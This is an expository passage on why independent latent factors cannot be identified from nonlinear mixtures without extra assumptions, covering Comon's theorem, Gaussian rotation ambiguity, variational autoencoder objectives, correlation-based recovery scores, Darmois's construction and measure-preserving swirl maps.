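# Why independent latent factors cannot be recovered from nonlinear mixtures without extra assumptions

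## What does it mean to recover hidden factors from data?

A latent factor is a hidden variable that a statistical model assumes helped to generate the data. Engineers explain the sound at several microphones by the voices of the people in the room, and machine-learning researchers train neural networks to find the few quantities that vary across a large collection of images. The modeller has to infer the factors from the data, and a model that reproduces the data well has not, in general, found the right ones. When factors combine nonlinearly, many different sets of factors yield exactly the same data, and more data of the same kind will not single out the true set. To identify it, the modeller needs a further assumption about how the factors combine or how they vary.

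Suppose each picture in a collection shows one coloured disc on a white background. The disc's horizontal position, u₁, and its hue, u₂, fully determine the picture and form the vector of factors u. A rendering program turns u into a picture x, which at 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels is a list of 12,288 numbers. The program is the mixing function f, so x = f(u). Someone who has only the pictures would train an encoder, a function that takes a picture x and returns a short code z, hoping that z₁ will be the position and z₂ the hue. (Some encoders return a distribution over codes instead.) Theorists usually assume that f is smooth and invertible, so different values of u always give different pictures. An encoder equal to the inverse of f would then return u exactly. The difficulty is distinguishing that encoder from others without seeing u.

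All this assumes one correct list of factors, but a system can have more than one. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of a resistor in a circuit, with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that returns only temperature and current loses no information, and one that returns all four is also correct, at another level of description. For the mathematics, we stipulate which list is the true one.

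### When data determine a model

Statisticians call the missing guarantee identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define it for a family of probability distributions P_λ, one for each value of a parameter λ. The family is identifiable if

P_λ(x) = P_λ′(x) for every possible observation x implies λ = λ′.

A family of models is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data. Identifiability depends on the family, not on the method used to fit it, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable family identifiable.

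A coin toss illustrates identifiability. If a real coin lands heads with unknown probability, the share of heads settles on that probability over enough tosses, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer program simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then printing "heads" if the number is zero or more and "tails" otherwise. The probability of heads is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so it depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A program with μ = 1 and σ = 2 prints heads about 69% of the time, and so does a program with μ = 5 and σ = 10. After a billion tosses, an observer would know the ratio to several decimal places but still could not tell the two programs apart.

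The observer could set σ = 1, and the data would then determine μ. But if the programmer used σ = 10, that value of μ would be ten times too small. A constraint can make an answer unique without making it correct, and this is true of every assumption that people add to a factor model.

The strict definition is too strong for factor models. A disc is in the same place whether its position is recorded in centimetres or inches, and whether position comes first or second in the list of factors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines identifiability up to an equivalence. The parameter is now a pair, the mixing function f and the distribution p of the factors. A class of such pairs is identifiable if any two pairs in it that give x the same distribution differ only by harmless changes, namely reordering the factors and applying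 an invertible function to each one separately. If an identifiable class contains the true model, then any model in the class that matches the distribution of x exactly has the true factors up to harmless changes. This guarantee does not cover data from a process outside the class, and an exact match requires unlimited data.

Some theorems guarantee recovery only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map. Such a map can mix position with hue, so it does not count as a harmless change here.

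### Independence, disentanglement and the Jacobian

Most methods assume that the factors are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the value of one does not change the distribution of the other. In the disc example, this holds if the mix of hues is the same at every position, and it fails if red discs tend to sit on the left. The joint density of independent factors is the product of their individual densities, p(u₁, u₂) = p₁(u₁) p₂(u₂). Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, which rules out only a straight-line trend.

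If the factors were independent before mixing, one might try to recover them by finding an encoder whose outputs are independent and assuming that it has undone the mixing. Researchers call the search for independent outputs independent component analysis, and the search for the true factors blind source separation. Gresele and colleagues distinguish the two, though the names are often used interchangeably, because an encoder can produce independent outputs without recovering the true factors.

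The encoder should disentangle the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues object, with some justification, that "disentanglement" is a vague term, but a usable definition is that each coordinate of the code responds to only one factor. Disentanglement in this sense is a property of the function from u through x to z, whereas independence is a property of the distribution of z.

The definition can be checked using the Jacobian of the function from u to z. This is the matrix of partial derivatives, whose entry ∂zᵢ/∂uⱼ in row i and column j is the rate at which zᵢ changes with uⱼ. For the code z = (3u₁, exp(u₂)), the rows are (3, 0) and (0, exp(u₂)). Each row has one non-zero entry, in the same place for every u, so the code is disentangled, although its first coordinate is position on another scale and its second is hue on a curved one. The code z = (0.71u₁ − 0.71u₂, 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂) is u rotated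 by 45 degrees, and its Jacobian has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). This code is not disentangled, because moving the disc changes both coordinates, and so does recolouring it. The rotation is invertible, so this code holds exactly as much information about the picture as the first one. Whether its coordinates are also independent depends on the distribution of the factors, and for one distribution they are.

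### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian exception

The simplest mixing function is a matrix. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so x = Au, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix of weights. Psychologists and statisticians have long used such models, usually with Gaussian factors, under the name factor analysis.

Let the n factors be independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. (Rescaling is harmless, so fixing the variance costs nothing.) Their joint density is

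p(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖u‖²), where ‖u‖² = u₁² + … + uₙ².

The density depends on u only through its distance from the origin. Such a distribution, with the same variance in every direction, is an isotropic Gaussian. Now let the mixing matrix be a rotation U, so that x = Uu and u = Uᵀx, where Uᵀ is the transpose of U and rotates back. The rule for changing variables in a density gives

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) · |det Uᵀ|.

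A rotation preserves lengths, so ‖Uᵀx‖ = ‖x‖, and it preserves volumes, so |det Uᵀ| = 1. What remains is

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²),

and U has dropped out. Every rotation gives the same distribution of observations, so no quantity of observations can reveal which rotation produced them.

Any linear Gaussian model has the same freedom. Let R(θ) rotate two factors by the angle θ. Then x = Au = (A R(θ)ᵀ)(R(θ)u), so rotating the factors and building the opposite rotation into the mixing matrix leaves x unchanged. With θ = 30 degrees, the first "voice" becomes 0.87u₁ − 0.5u₂, a blend of both speakers, and the Gaussian model fits the recordings exactly as well as before. Hyvärinen and colleagues support the same conclusion with a rough count. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and n observed variables have n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, while the mixing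 matrix has n² unknown entries. With ten factors, that makes 55 equations for 100 unknowns. The difference, 45, is exactly the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

This freedom disappears when at most one factor is Gaussian. The result is usually called Comon's theorem, after Comon (1994), *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved the underlying mathematics in the 1950s. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a modern version with a full proof. Suppose x = Au, where A is square and invertible and the factors in u are independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. If x = A′u′ is another description of the same data, with A′ invertible and the factors in u′ independent and non-constant, then A′ = APD, where P is a permutation matrix and D is diagonal. The factors in u′ are therefore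 the same as those in u, up to order and scale. If both sets of factors have mean zero and variance one, they can differ only in order and sign.

Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. In the diamond, an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. The rotated coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so requiring independence rules them out. Only the Gaussian has both independent coordinates and a perfectly round shape, so only for Gaussian factors does requiring independence fail to rule out the rotation.

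A single Gaussian factor does not prevent recovery of the factors, because a rotation needs a second Gaussian factor to mix it with. Two are enough to prevent it, because rotating them together does not change the distribution of x. In a model with five factors, two of them Gaussian, this holds when the pair is rotated and the other three are left alone.

The theorem applies more narrowly than its usual one-line statement suggests. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that "at most one Gaussian" is the exact criterion only when there are no more factors than observed variables. Separating three speakers with two microphones, for example, requires other conditions. If the recordings also contain Gaussian noise, Forré's general result recovers non-Gaussian factors only up to an unknown Gaussian addition, unless the factors have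 no Gaussian part that can be split off. The mixing must also be linear, since non-Gaussianity alone does not help when f is nonlinear.

### How researchers score recovery

To test how well a trained encoder recovers the factors, researchers simulate factors u, mix them with a known f, train the encoder on x alone and compare its output z with u. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, which Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used on mixtures of twenty simulated signals in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. Researchers compute the absolute correlation between every true factor and every coordinate of z, find the one-to-one matching with the highest average, and report that average, which lies between 0 and 1. The matching makes the score independent of the coordinates' order, and absolute correlation makes it independent of their scale,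 which are the same two properties that Comon's theorem leaves undetermined.

The mean correlation coefficient is easy to misread. Suppose a code rotates two independent factors of equal variance by an angle θ. The four absolute correlations between factors and code are |cos θ| and |sin θ|, twice each, so a rotation of 30 degrees scores 0.87. The worst possible rotation, 45 degrees, scores 0.71. With two factors, 0.71 therefore indicates complete mixing, not partial success. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) warns that several recent implementations report a squared variant, which lowers any score less than 1, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

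Nonlinear reparametrisations cause the opposite error. If a standard Gaussian factor u₁ appears in the code as its cube, the code has recovered it up to a harmless change, but the Pearson correlation between the two is only 0.77, lower than the 0.87 for the code that blends two factors at 30 degrees. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable energy-based models, describes the score as invariant to component-wise transformations, but with Pearson correlation this holds only for shifts and rescalings. Rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of values, gives the cubed factor a score of 1. A different score, R², measures how well a linear function of the code predicts the factors. Any rotated code gets a perfect R², so R² cannot detect rotations.

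Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on hand-built codes, so any error came from the scores and not from training. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the mean correlation coefficient of a thoroughly mixed code approached 1. A code that kept one factor out of ten and dropped the rest scored 1, because only matched pairs count toward the score. Random noise scored 0.83 when the code had half as many coordinates as samples. The researchers advise using far more samples than coordinates and reporting a random encoder's score next to the trained encoder's.

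## How can a code be independent of a variable and still depend on it?

The rotations in the linear Gaussian model used the same angle for every picture. The angle can instead depend on another variable s, the state, which varies from picture to picture. The rotated code is then statistically independent of s, even though changing s changes the code.

This is possible because "depends on" has two meanings. The code z depends on s statistically if, across the whole collection of pictures, knowing s changes the distribution of z. It depends on s functionally if changing s in a single picture, while u stays the same, changes the value of z.

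A code z can be independent of a variable s even when s helps determine its value. Suppose a hidden factor u and the variable s are the results of two separate fair coin tosses, each written as 0 or 1. Let z equal u when s = 0 and 1 − u when s = 1. For either value of s, z is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so knowing s does not help predict z. Yet for any given u, changing s always changes z. Fawkes and Evans (2023) use this example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* to show that two definitions of invariance are not equivalent. Here z satisfies the definition that compares its distributions under the two values of s, but for every u it violates the definition that compares its values.

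### Rotating a Gaussian by a state-dependent angle

The rotation is a continuous version of the two coins. Return to the pictures of a coloured disc, but let the background be grey, with a brightness s between 0 (black) and 1 (white) that has nothing to do with the disc. Measure the position u₁ and the hue u₂ on scales that make them independent standard Gaussians. The picture now depends on the factors and the state, x = f(u, s). An encoder can read the brightness off the picture, so nothing stops it from computing

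z = R(θ(s)) u, that is, z₁ = cos θ(s) u₁ − sin θ(s) u₂ and z₂ = sin θ(s) u₁ + cos θ(s) u₂.

If θ(s) = 90° × s, the code is u itself on a black background and u rotated by 90° on a white one.

To find the distribution of z, fix s. R(θ(s)) is then one particular rotation, and the calculation from the linear Gaussian model applies:

p(z | s) = (1/2π) exp(−½‖R(θ(s))ᵀz‖²) = (1/2π) exp(−½‖z‖²).

The density p(z | s) does not depend on the state s, so z has the same distribution for every s and is statistically independent of it. The density also factors into a part for z₁ and a part for z₂, so the two coordinates are independent of each other. The mutual information between z and s is the average of log[p(z | s)/p(z)]. The ratio is always 1, so the mutual information is exactly zero for any function θ.

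Now hold u fixed and vary s. Differentiating the two coordinates gives

∂z/∂s = θ′(s) (−z₂, z₁),

with θ in radians. The vector (−z₂, z₁) is z turned by a right angle, so it has the same length as z, and the code moves at speed |θ′(s)| ‖z‖. In the example θ′(s) is π/2, and the average length of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian vector is about 1.25, so the code moves on average 1.97 units per unit of brightness. An encoder with a steeper θ would have a faster-moving code, and the mutual information would still be zero.

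The table shows the code of one disc, u = (1, 0.5), on three backgrounds. The last column instead gives the disc whose code is (1, 0.5) on each background.

| Brightness s | Angle | Code of the disc u = (1, 0.5) | Disc whose code is (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2/3 | 60° | (0.067, 1.116) | (0.933, −0.616) |
| 1 | 90° | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) |

The third column shows the functional dependence, where the disc stays fixed while its code moves along a circle of radius 1.118. The last column explains the statistical independence. The code (1, 0.5) could come from any of three discs, one for each background. All three are the same distance from the origin, so they are equally common, and the code makes no background more likely than another. When s changes and one disc's code moves away from a point, another disc's code takes its place. A map that moves individual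 points but leaves their distribution unchanged is called a measure-preserving transformation.

Others have published the same construction for particular models. In *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness* (2021), Foster, Vezér and colleagues prove a version for a two-valued s, such as whether a cell received a drug, in which the model rotates the hidden factors for one group only. In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (2023), Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman split the values of s into any two sets and apply an arbitrary rotation to one of them. Both papers study counterfactual predictions, which the rotation makes wrong.

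### The same trick with a noisy encoder

In practice many encoders are noisy. The most common kind belongs to a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that researchers train together. The encoder turns a picture into a Gaussian distribution over codes, and the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from a random draw z. In the version where both networks also receive s, training maximises

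(average of log p(x | z, s) over draws of z) − β KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution, and N(0, I) is the prior, a standard Gaussian fixed in advance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The weight β is 1 in the original method. So the objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder distributions that differ from the prior.

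Suppose an encoder recovers the true factors apart from some noise, so that its distribution has mean ρu and covariance (1 − ρ²)I, for some ρ between 0 and 1. A second encoder has mean ρR(θ(s))u and the same covariance. Three short calculations show that the objective has the same value for both.

For a fixed s, the rival's mean is a rotated Gaussian vector with covariance ρ²I. Independent noise adds (1 − ρ²)I, which brings the total covariance to I. The distribution of codes over all pictures with state s is therefore exactly N(0, I). This is true for every s, so the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole data set, is also N(0, I).

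The penalty for a single picture works out as

KL = ½ρ²‖u‖² − ρ² − log(1 − ρ²),

which contains the length of u but no angle. With ρ = 0.9 and u = (1, 0.5), both encoders pay 1.36 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The average over all pictures is −log(1 − ρ²), or 1.66 nats. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, recall a general identity that explains this number: the average penalty equals the mutual information between picture and code plus the divergence of the aggregated posterior from the prior. The second part is zero for both encoders, so all 1.66 nats pay for information about the picture, and the two codes carry equal amounts of it.

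The reconstruction term is also the same, because the rival's decoder receives s and can rotate each z back by θ(s) before doing whatever the original decoder did. Rotating the mean back gives ρu, and rotating the noise back leaves its distribution unchanged because the noise is isotropic. The rotated code therefore has the same distribution as the code the original encoder would have produced for the same input.

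Every term of the objective has the same value for the original and rotated models, however much data there is. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a single fixed rotation, with any β and any Gaussian encoder, provided that the covariance rotates with the mean. Once the networks receive s, the same argument applies to each value of s separately, so the angle can be any function of s.

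The rotation is large compared with the noise. At ρ = 0.9, the code of the disc (1, 0.5) has mean (0.9, 0.45) on a black background and (−0.45, 0.9) on a white one. These points are 1.42 apart, more than three times the noise standard deviation of 0.44.

The equality relies on the noise being the same in all directions. Many variational autoencoders let the variances differ but forbid correlated noise. Such an encoder cannot reproduce every rotated code, which helps explain why *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) reports that these models consistently align their coordinates with the factors. The calculation also shows only that the objective does not penalize a rotated code, not that a trained network will learn one.

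### Matching the prior, independence, and not responding

People who check a trained code often want to know that it does not respond to s at all: change the background, and the code of the disc stays where it was. What they can measure is usually weaker. They may find that the codes, pooled over all pictures, match the prior. Or they may find that z is independent of s. A single identity, which appears inside a longer decomposition by Bach and colleagues, relates these two findings:

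average over s of KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)) = I(z; s) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | s) is the distribution of codes among pictures with state s, q(z) is the aggregated posterior, p(z) is the prior and I is mutual information. Neither term on the right can be negative. A close match between q(z) and p(z) makes the last term small but does not constrain I(z; s).

I(z; s) can be as large as possible. Draw z from a standard Gaussian, cut the space into K regions of equal probability, and let the label s be the region in which z lies. The codes are still exactly Gaussian, because labelling does not change them, yet they determine the label completely. The mutual information is therefore log K, the maximum for K equally common labels. An encoder could do this to the disc pictures if all backgrounds were black or white. It would map positions on white backgrounds to positive numbers and positions on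 black backgrounds to negative numbers, spaced so that the two halves together form a bell curve, and the sign of the code would then reveal the background.

Bach and colleagues concede that their construction is a deliberate worst case, so they also measured trained models on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They compared the codes with a standard Gaussian using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. Then they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the digit from the code, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

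| Model | Discrepancy from the prior | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0002 | 87.4% |
| WAE-MMD, which directly penalises the discrepancy | 0.0576 | 93.0% |
| β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between coordinates | 0.0002 | 73.9% |
| FactorVAE, which does the same by another method | 0.0009 | 75.9% |
| F-CS-WAE, with separate codes for content and style | 0.0013 | 100.0% |
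| F-CS-WAE, with a separate match for each digit | 0.0015 | 42.6% |

The models in the top four rows have a single code, which must contain the digit for the decoder to redraw it, so their probe scores show only that a Gaussian fit does not remove a label. F-CS-WAE is a fairer test because it stores the digit in a content code and is supposed to keep only the manner of writing in its style code. The probe still identified the digit from the style code every time.

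The decoder also used the leak. During training it only received content and style codes from the same image, so it could take the digit from either. When the researchers combined the content code of one digit with the style code of another, a separate classifier assigned 96.5% of the resulting images to the digit that supplied the style. When they tried to generate a particular digit with a style code drawn from the Gaussian prior, they got the right digit 16% of the time.

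Matching the style codes to the prior separately for each digit puts the left-hand side of the identity into the training objective, which penalises the leak directly. This cut probe accuracy to 42.6% and raised the share of correct digits to 66%. Gradient reversal, which trains the encoder against a classifier trained to recover the digit, cut probe accuracy to 21%. These results come from single training runs, but both suggest that independence is hard to reach even with labels.

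Suppose one of these remedies worked perfectly, so that the style codes of every digit followed a standard Gaussian and both terms of the identity were zero. The encoder could still rotate the style codes by a different angle for each digit, and the decoder could undo the rotation after reading the digit from the content code. Slant might be the first coordinate for threes and the second for sevens. A test that compares the distributions of style codes digit by digit would not detect these rotations.

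Fawkes and Evans examine how much z can respond to s when the two are independent and each takes two values. Any causal model of such data is a mixture of four types of case: z is always 0, z is always 1, z equals s, or z is the opposite of s. Independence requires only that the last two types be equally common. If z is 0 half the time, those two types can make up any share of the population, from none to all. If z is 0 in 90% of cases, s has no effect on z in at least 80% of cases, but this limit comes from the lopsided distribution of z. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions gives a bound by itself.

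They add that among discrete models satisfying the independence conditions, those without any response have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never lack a response. This is less of a concern in practice because nobody picks mechanisms at random. If s has no causal path to z, as when z is a function of u alone, there is no response by construction.

It is easy to mistake independence for a lack of response. *The Causal Round Trip* (Wu, Wang and Li, 2025) states a theorem about a variable determined jointly by a hidden noise term and some observed parents. Under the theorem, if the mechanism is invertible in the noise and a learned code is independent of the parents, then the code is an equivalent representation of the noise. With s as the parents and u as the noise, the rotated Gaussian meets those conditions but is not a function of u alone, so the theorem as stated needs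 a further condition.

### What an independence test can detect

A test of independence between z and s compares their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. For the rotated code, these distributions are the same. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore reject independence 5% of the time, whatever statistic it uses and however many pictures it is given. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for a fixed rotation of a Gaussian, which no criterion based on the distribution of the code can detect. The paper therefore uses evidence from how each observed variable depends on each factor.

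The rotation becomes visible once u is available. For each state, the covariance between code and factors is

E[z uᵀ | s] = R(θ(s)),

or ρR(θ(s)) for the noisy encoder. On a black background z₁ and u₁ have correlation 1. At brightness 2/3 the correlation is 0.5, and on a white background it is 0. So z is independent of s, and u is independent of s, but the pair (z, u) is not. The coins behave in the same way: neither z nor u alone says anything about s, and together they determine it.

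Testing the pair requires u, which researchers have in simulations but seldom elsewhere. Even in simulations, they can miss the problem if they score each state separately. Suppose half the backgrounds are black and half are white. The code is (u₁, u₂) on black backgrounds and (−u₂, u₁) on white ones. Within each group the code is disentangled, with each coordinate tracking exactly one factor, so the mean correlation coefficient is a perfect 1. Across both groups, each coordinate has an absolute correlation of only 0.5 with each factor, because the factor it tracks changes with the background, and the score falls to 0.5.

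Two partial checks are possible without access to u. If an experimenter can photograph the same disc against two backgrounds, any difference between the two codes beyond the encoder's noise is a response to s, even if the disc's true position and hue are unknown. The second check is to train two encoders separately and test whether their codes, taken as a pair, are independent of s. If both codes are functions of u alone, the pair must be independent of s, so a failure shows that at least one encoder responds to s. Passing doesn't rule out a response to s, because both encoders might have learned the same rotation.

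This limits what a published independence test can support. *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (2023) reports that tests between learned codes and the observed parents consistently failed to reject independence. This is good evidence for a condition that the paper's theorems need, but it is no evidence against a rotation when the code has several dimensions. The result is much more informative for a one-dimensional code.

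### Why one dimension is different

Let u be a single standard Gaussian factor and let z = g(u, s), where for each s the function g is continuous and invertible in u. A continuous invertible function on a line must either rise everywhere or fall everywhere. Suppose that it rises. The codes below g(a, s) then come from exactly the factors below a, so

P(z ≤ g(a, s) | s) = P(u ≤ a) = Φ(a).

If z is independent of s, the left-hand side is F(g(a, s)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of z, which is the same for every state. So g(a, s) = F⁻¹(Φ(a)), which does not depend on s. If the function is decreasing, the same argument gives g(a, s) = F⁻¹(1 − Φ(a)). When z is itself a standard Gaussian, the two solutions are z = u and z = −u, and s can only determine which one applies.

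The argument works because points on a line have an order, which the map from factor to code must either preserve or reverse. The factor value with 30% of the population below it must therefore map to the code value with 30% of the population below it, or with 30% above it if the order is reversed.

If s varies continuously and the code varies continuously with it, even the sign of a one-dimensional code is fixed. To change sign, the code of u = 1 would have to pass through 0 on its way from 1 to −1, but only u = 0 can have the code 0. In two dimensions, the code of (1, 0) can reach (−1, 0) by going around the origin, and every rotation along the way preserves the distribution.

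A discrete state can still flip the sign of the relationship between u and x. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give an example in which u is uniform between 0 and 1 and the observation x equals u in state 1. In state 0, the mechanism could be x = u − 1 or x = −u. Both make x uniform between −1 and 0, so we cannot tell from the data whether x = −0.3 came from u = 0.7, as under the first mechanism, or from u = 0.3, as under the second.

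The usual remedy is to assume that the mechanism increases with u in every state. Their theorem for the one-dimensional case assumes this, as does the one in *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries*. The encoder must also keep the same direction in every state. If it returned u in one state and 1 − u in another, its code would be uniform in both and would pass any independence test.

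Continuity matters as well. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, the code "u + s, minus 1 if the total reaches 1" is uniform for every s between 0 and 1, yet it shifts one for one with s. The jump from 1 back to 0 breaks the order. Hue has no such jump, because it is a position on a circle, the colour wheel. If the hues are spread evenly around the wheel, an encoder that records hue as an angle can rotate the wheel by an amount that depends on the background brightness s. The resulting code is one-dimensional, continuous, invertible and independent of s, but its error differs for every brightness. The guarantee therefore covers factors that lie on a line, such as the disc's position, but not every factor that a single number describes.

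Several factors have no natural order, so a modeller who wants the same guarantee has to impose one. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that giving treated and untreated cases the same distribution of codes does not determine which code corresponds to which u. One of its remedies is to put the coordinates in a fixed sequence and assume that each one increases with its own factor, given those before it. The one-dimensional argument then applies to one coordinate at a time. A state-dependent rotation violates this assumption, because at 90 degrees the first coordinate of the code is −u₂, which does not depend on u₁.

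## Why does the same ambiguity arise for every distribution of factors?

For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are maps that mix the factors but leave their joint distribution unchanged. The state-dependent rotation is an example for the Gaussian, which is round and can therefore turn without changing shape, but such maps also exist for distributions that aren't round. Each map produces an alternative model of the same data.

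The rotation maps the pair (s, u) to (s, R(θ(s))u). For every s, the rotated factors have the same Gaussian distribution as u, so the joint distribution of the pair does not change, which makes the rotation a measure-preserving transformation of the pair.

Any measure-preserving transformation of the factors gives a rival model. Let u be the vector of all the factors, and let m be an invertible map for which m(u) has the same distribution as u. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares the mixing function f with f ∘ m, which applies m first and then f. Because u and m(u) have the same distribution, the two models produce the same distribution of pictures. An encoder that inverts the rival model returns m⁻¹(u). The coordinates of m⁻¹(u) are independent and have exactly the distribution of the true factors,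 but if m mixes position with hue, so does the encoder.

We still need to find a blending m for factors that are not Gaussian. If every mixing function in the class must be linear, m must be linear too, because otherwise f ∘ m would fall outside the class. By Comon's theorem, no linear map can blend independent factors and preserve their distribution when at most one of them is Gaussian. If f can be any smooth invertible function, m can be one too, and the ambiguity no longer requires Gaussian factors.

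Buchholz and colleagues point out that a blending map for one distribution can be used to construct one for any other. Let k be a map that blends two uniform factors on the unit square and preserves their distribution. Let F replace each factor by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1, so that F(u) = (F₁(u₁), F₂(u₂)), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of uᵢ. The percentiles are uniform whatever the distribution of u, so the map F⁻¹ ∘ k ∘ F, which turns the factors into percentiles, blends the percentiles and converts them back to the original scales, always preserves the distribution of u.

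### Independent outputs from any data

The oldest construction does not even start from the true factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to the statistician Georges Darmois in 1952. Take two observed variables, say the height x₁ and the weight x₂ of a person, and compute

z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Here z₁ is the person's height percentile, and z₂ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. Tall people weigh more on average, so height and weight are dependent. But z₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so z₁ and z₂ are independent. With more variables, z₃ is the percentile of x₃ among people with the same x₁ and x₂, and so on.

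Let u₁ and u₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be x₁ = u₁ + u₂ and x₂ = u₁. If we start with x₂, its percentile is u₁. Given u₁, x₁ is uniform between u₁ and u₁ + 1, so its percentile is u₂. Starting with x₂ therefore recovers the true factors.

The construction can instead start with x₁, the sum of the factors. When the sum is greater than 1, its percentile is 1 − (2 − x₁)²/2, and u₁ given x₁ is uniform between x₁ − 1 and 1. The factors (0.5, 0.8) have the sum 1.3 and receive the code (0.755, 0.286). The factors (0.6, 0.8) receive the code (0.820, 0.333), so a change in u₁ alone changes both coordinates. This code is also a pair of independent uniform variables, with the same distribution as the correct code. Independence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the correct code, though someone who knew that the mixture was linear could choose it by requiring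 a linear encoder.

Reversing the construction gives a complete alternative model of the data. The model draws z₁ and sets x₁ to the corresponding quantile, then draws z₂ and sets x₂ to the corresponding quantile among cases with that x₁. Here x₁ depends only on z₁, so x₁ itself counts as a factor, on a different scale. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) calls this an "absurd case", since any observed variable could count as an independent component.

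Hyvärinen and colleagues add that one can transform the data before applying the construction. If one replaces x₁ with another function of the two variables, such as the ratio of weight to height, that ratio passes for a factor too. For the disc pictures, the two variables would be any two coordinates that locate a picture on the two-dimensional surface of possible pictures. Buchholz and colleagues note that one can learn this surface from the observations under mild conditions.

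Assuming particular distributions for the factors does not remove the ambiguity. The outputs are uniform, and a uniform variable can be converted to any other continuous distribution by applying that distribution's inverse cumulative distribution function. So if the modeller knows that the true factors follow, for example, an exponential and a triangular distribution, the false factors can be given exactly those distributions. Non-Gaussianity, which makes recovery possible in the linear case, therefore does not help here.

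Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction would give independent outputs from height and weight even if the quantities that determine them were dependent. An analyst who finds independent components in a data set therefore learns nothing about whether the factors that generated the data are independent.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen brought the problem to the attention of signal-processing researchers in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998). They showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and that families of them with adjustable parameters can be written down. Their 1999 journal article became the standard reference. In *Publications*, an annotated list, Hyvärinen summarises the article as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure".

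In solutions produced by Darmois's construction, x₁ depends on only one of the recovered components. A modeller might try to exclude such solutions by requiring every observed variable to depend on every factor. But the 1999 article contains another construction, which starts from the true model and whose solutions need not have this property.

### A rotation whose angle depends on the radius

Let u₁ and u₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that u is spread evenly over a square. Rotating the whole square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, which changes the distribution. To avoid this, rotate only the points inside a circle that fits within the square, and let the rotation fade to nothing at the circle's edge:

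m(u) = R(a(‖u‖ − c)) u if ‖u‖ ≤ c, and m(u) = u otherwise.

Here c is the radius of the circle, between 0 and 1, and a is any non-zero number. The result is a swirl in which points on the edge stay where they are and points closer to the centre rotate through larger angles.

The map leaves the uniform distribution unchanged because it turns every point of a thin ring inside the circle by the same angle, and the distribution is equally dense all the way around the ring. In polar coordinates, the map sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + a(r − c)). It leaves r unchanged and its Jacobian is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so it preserves the area element r dr dφ.

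*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the swirl with c = 0.9 and a = 3.6. The point (0.3, 0.4) lies at radius 0.5, so it turns by 3.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −1.44 radians, or about −83 degrees, and lands at (0.436, −0.245). The point (0.7, 0.7) lies outside the circle of radius 0.9, so it does not move. After the swirl, the two coordinates are still independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

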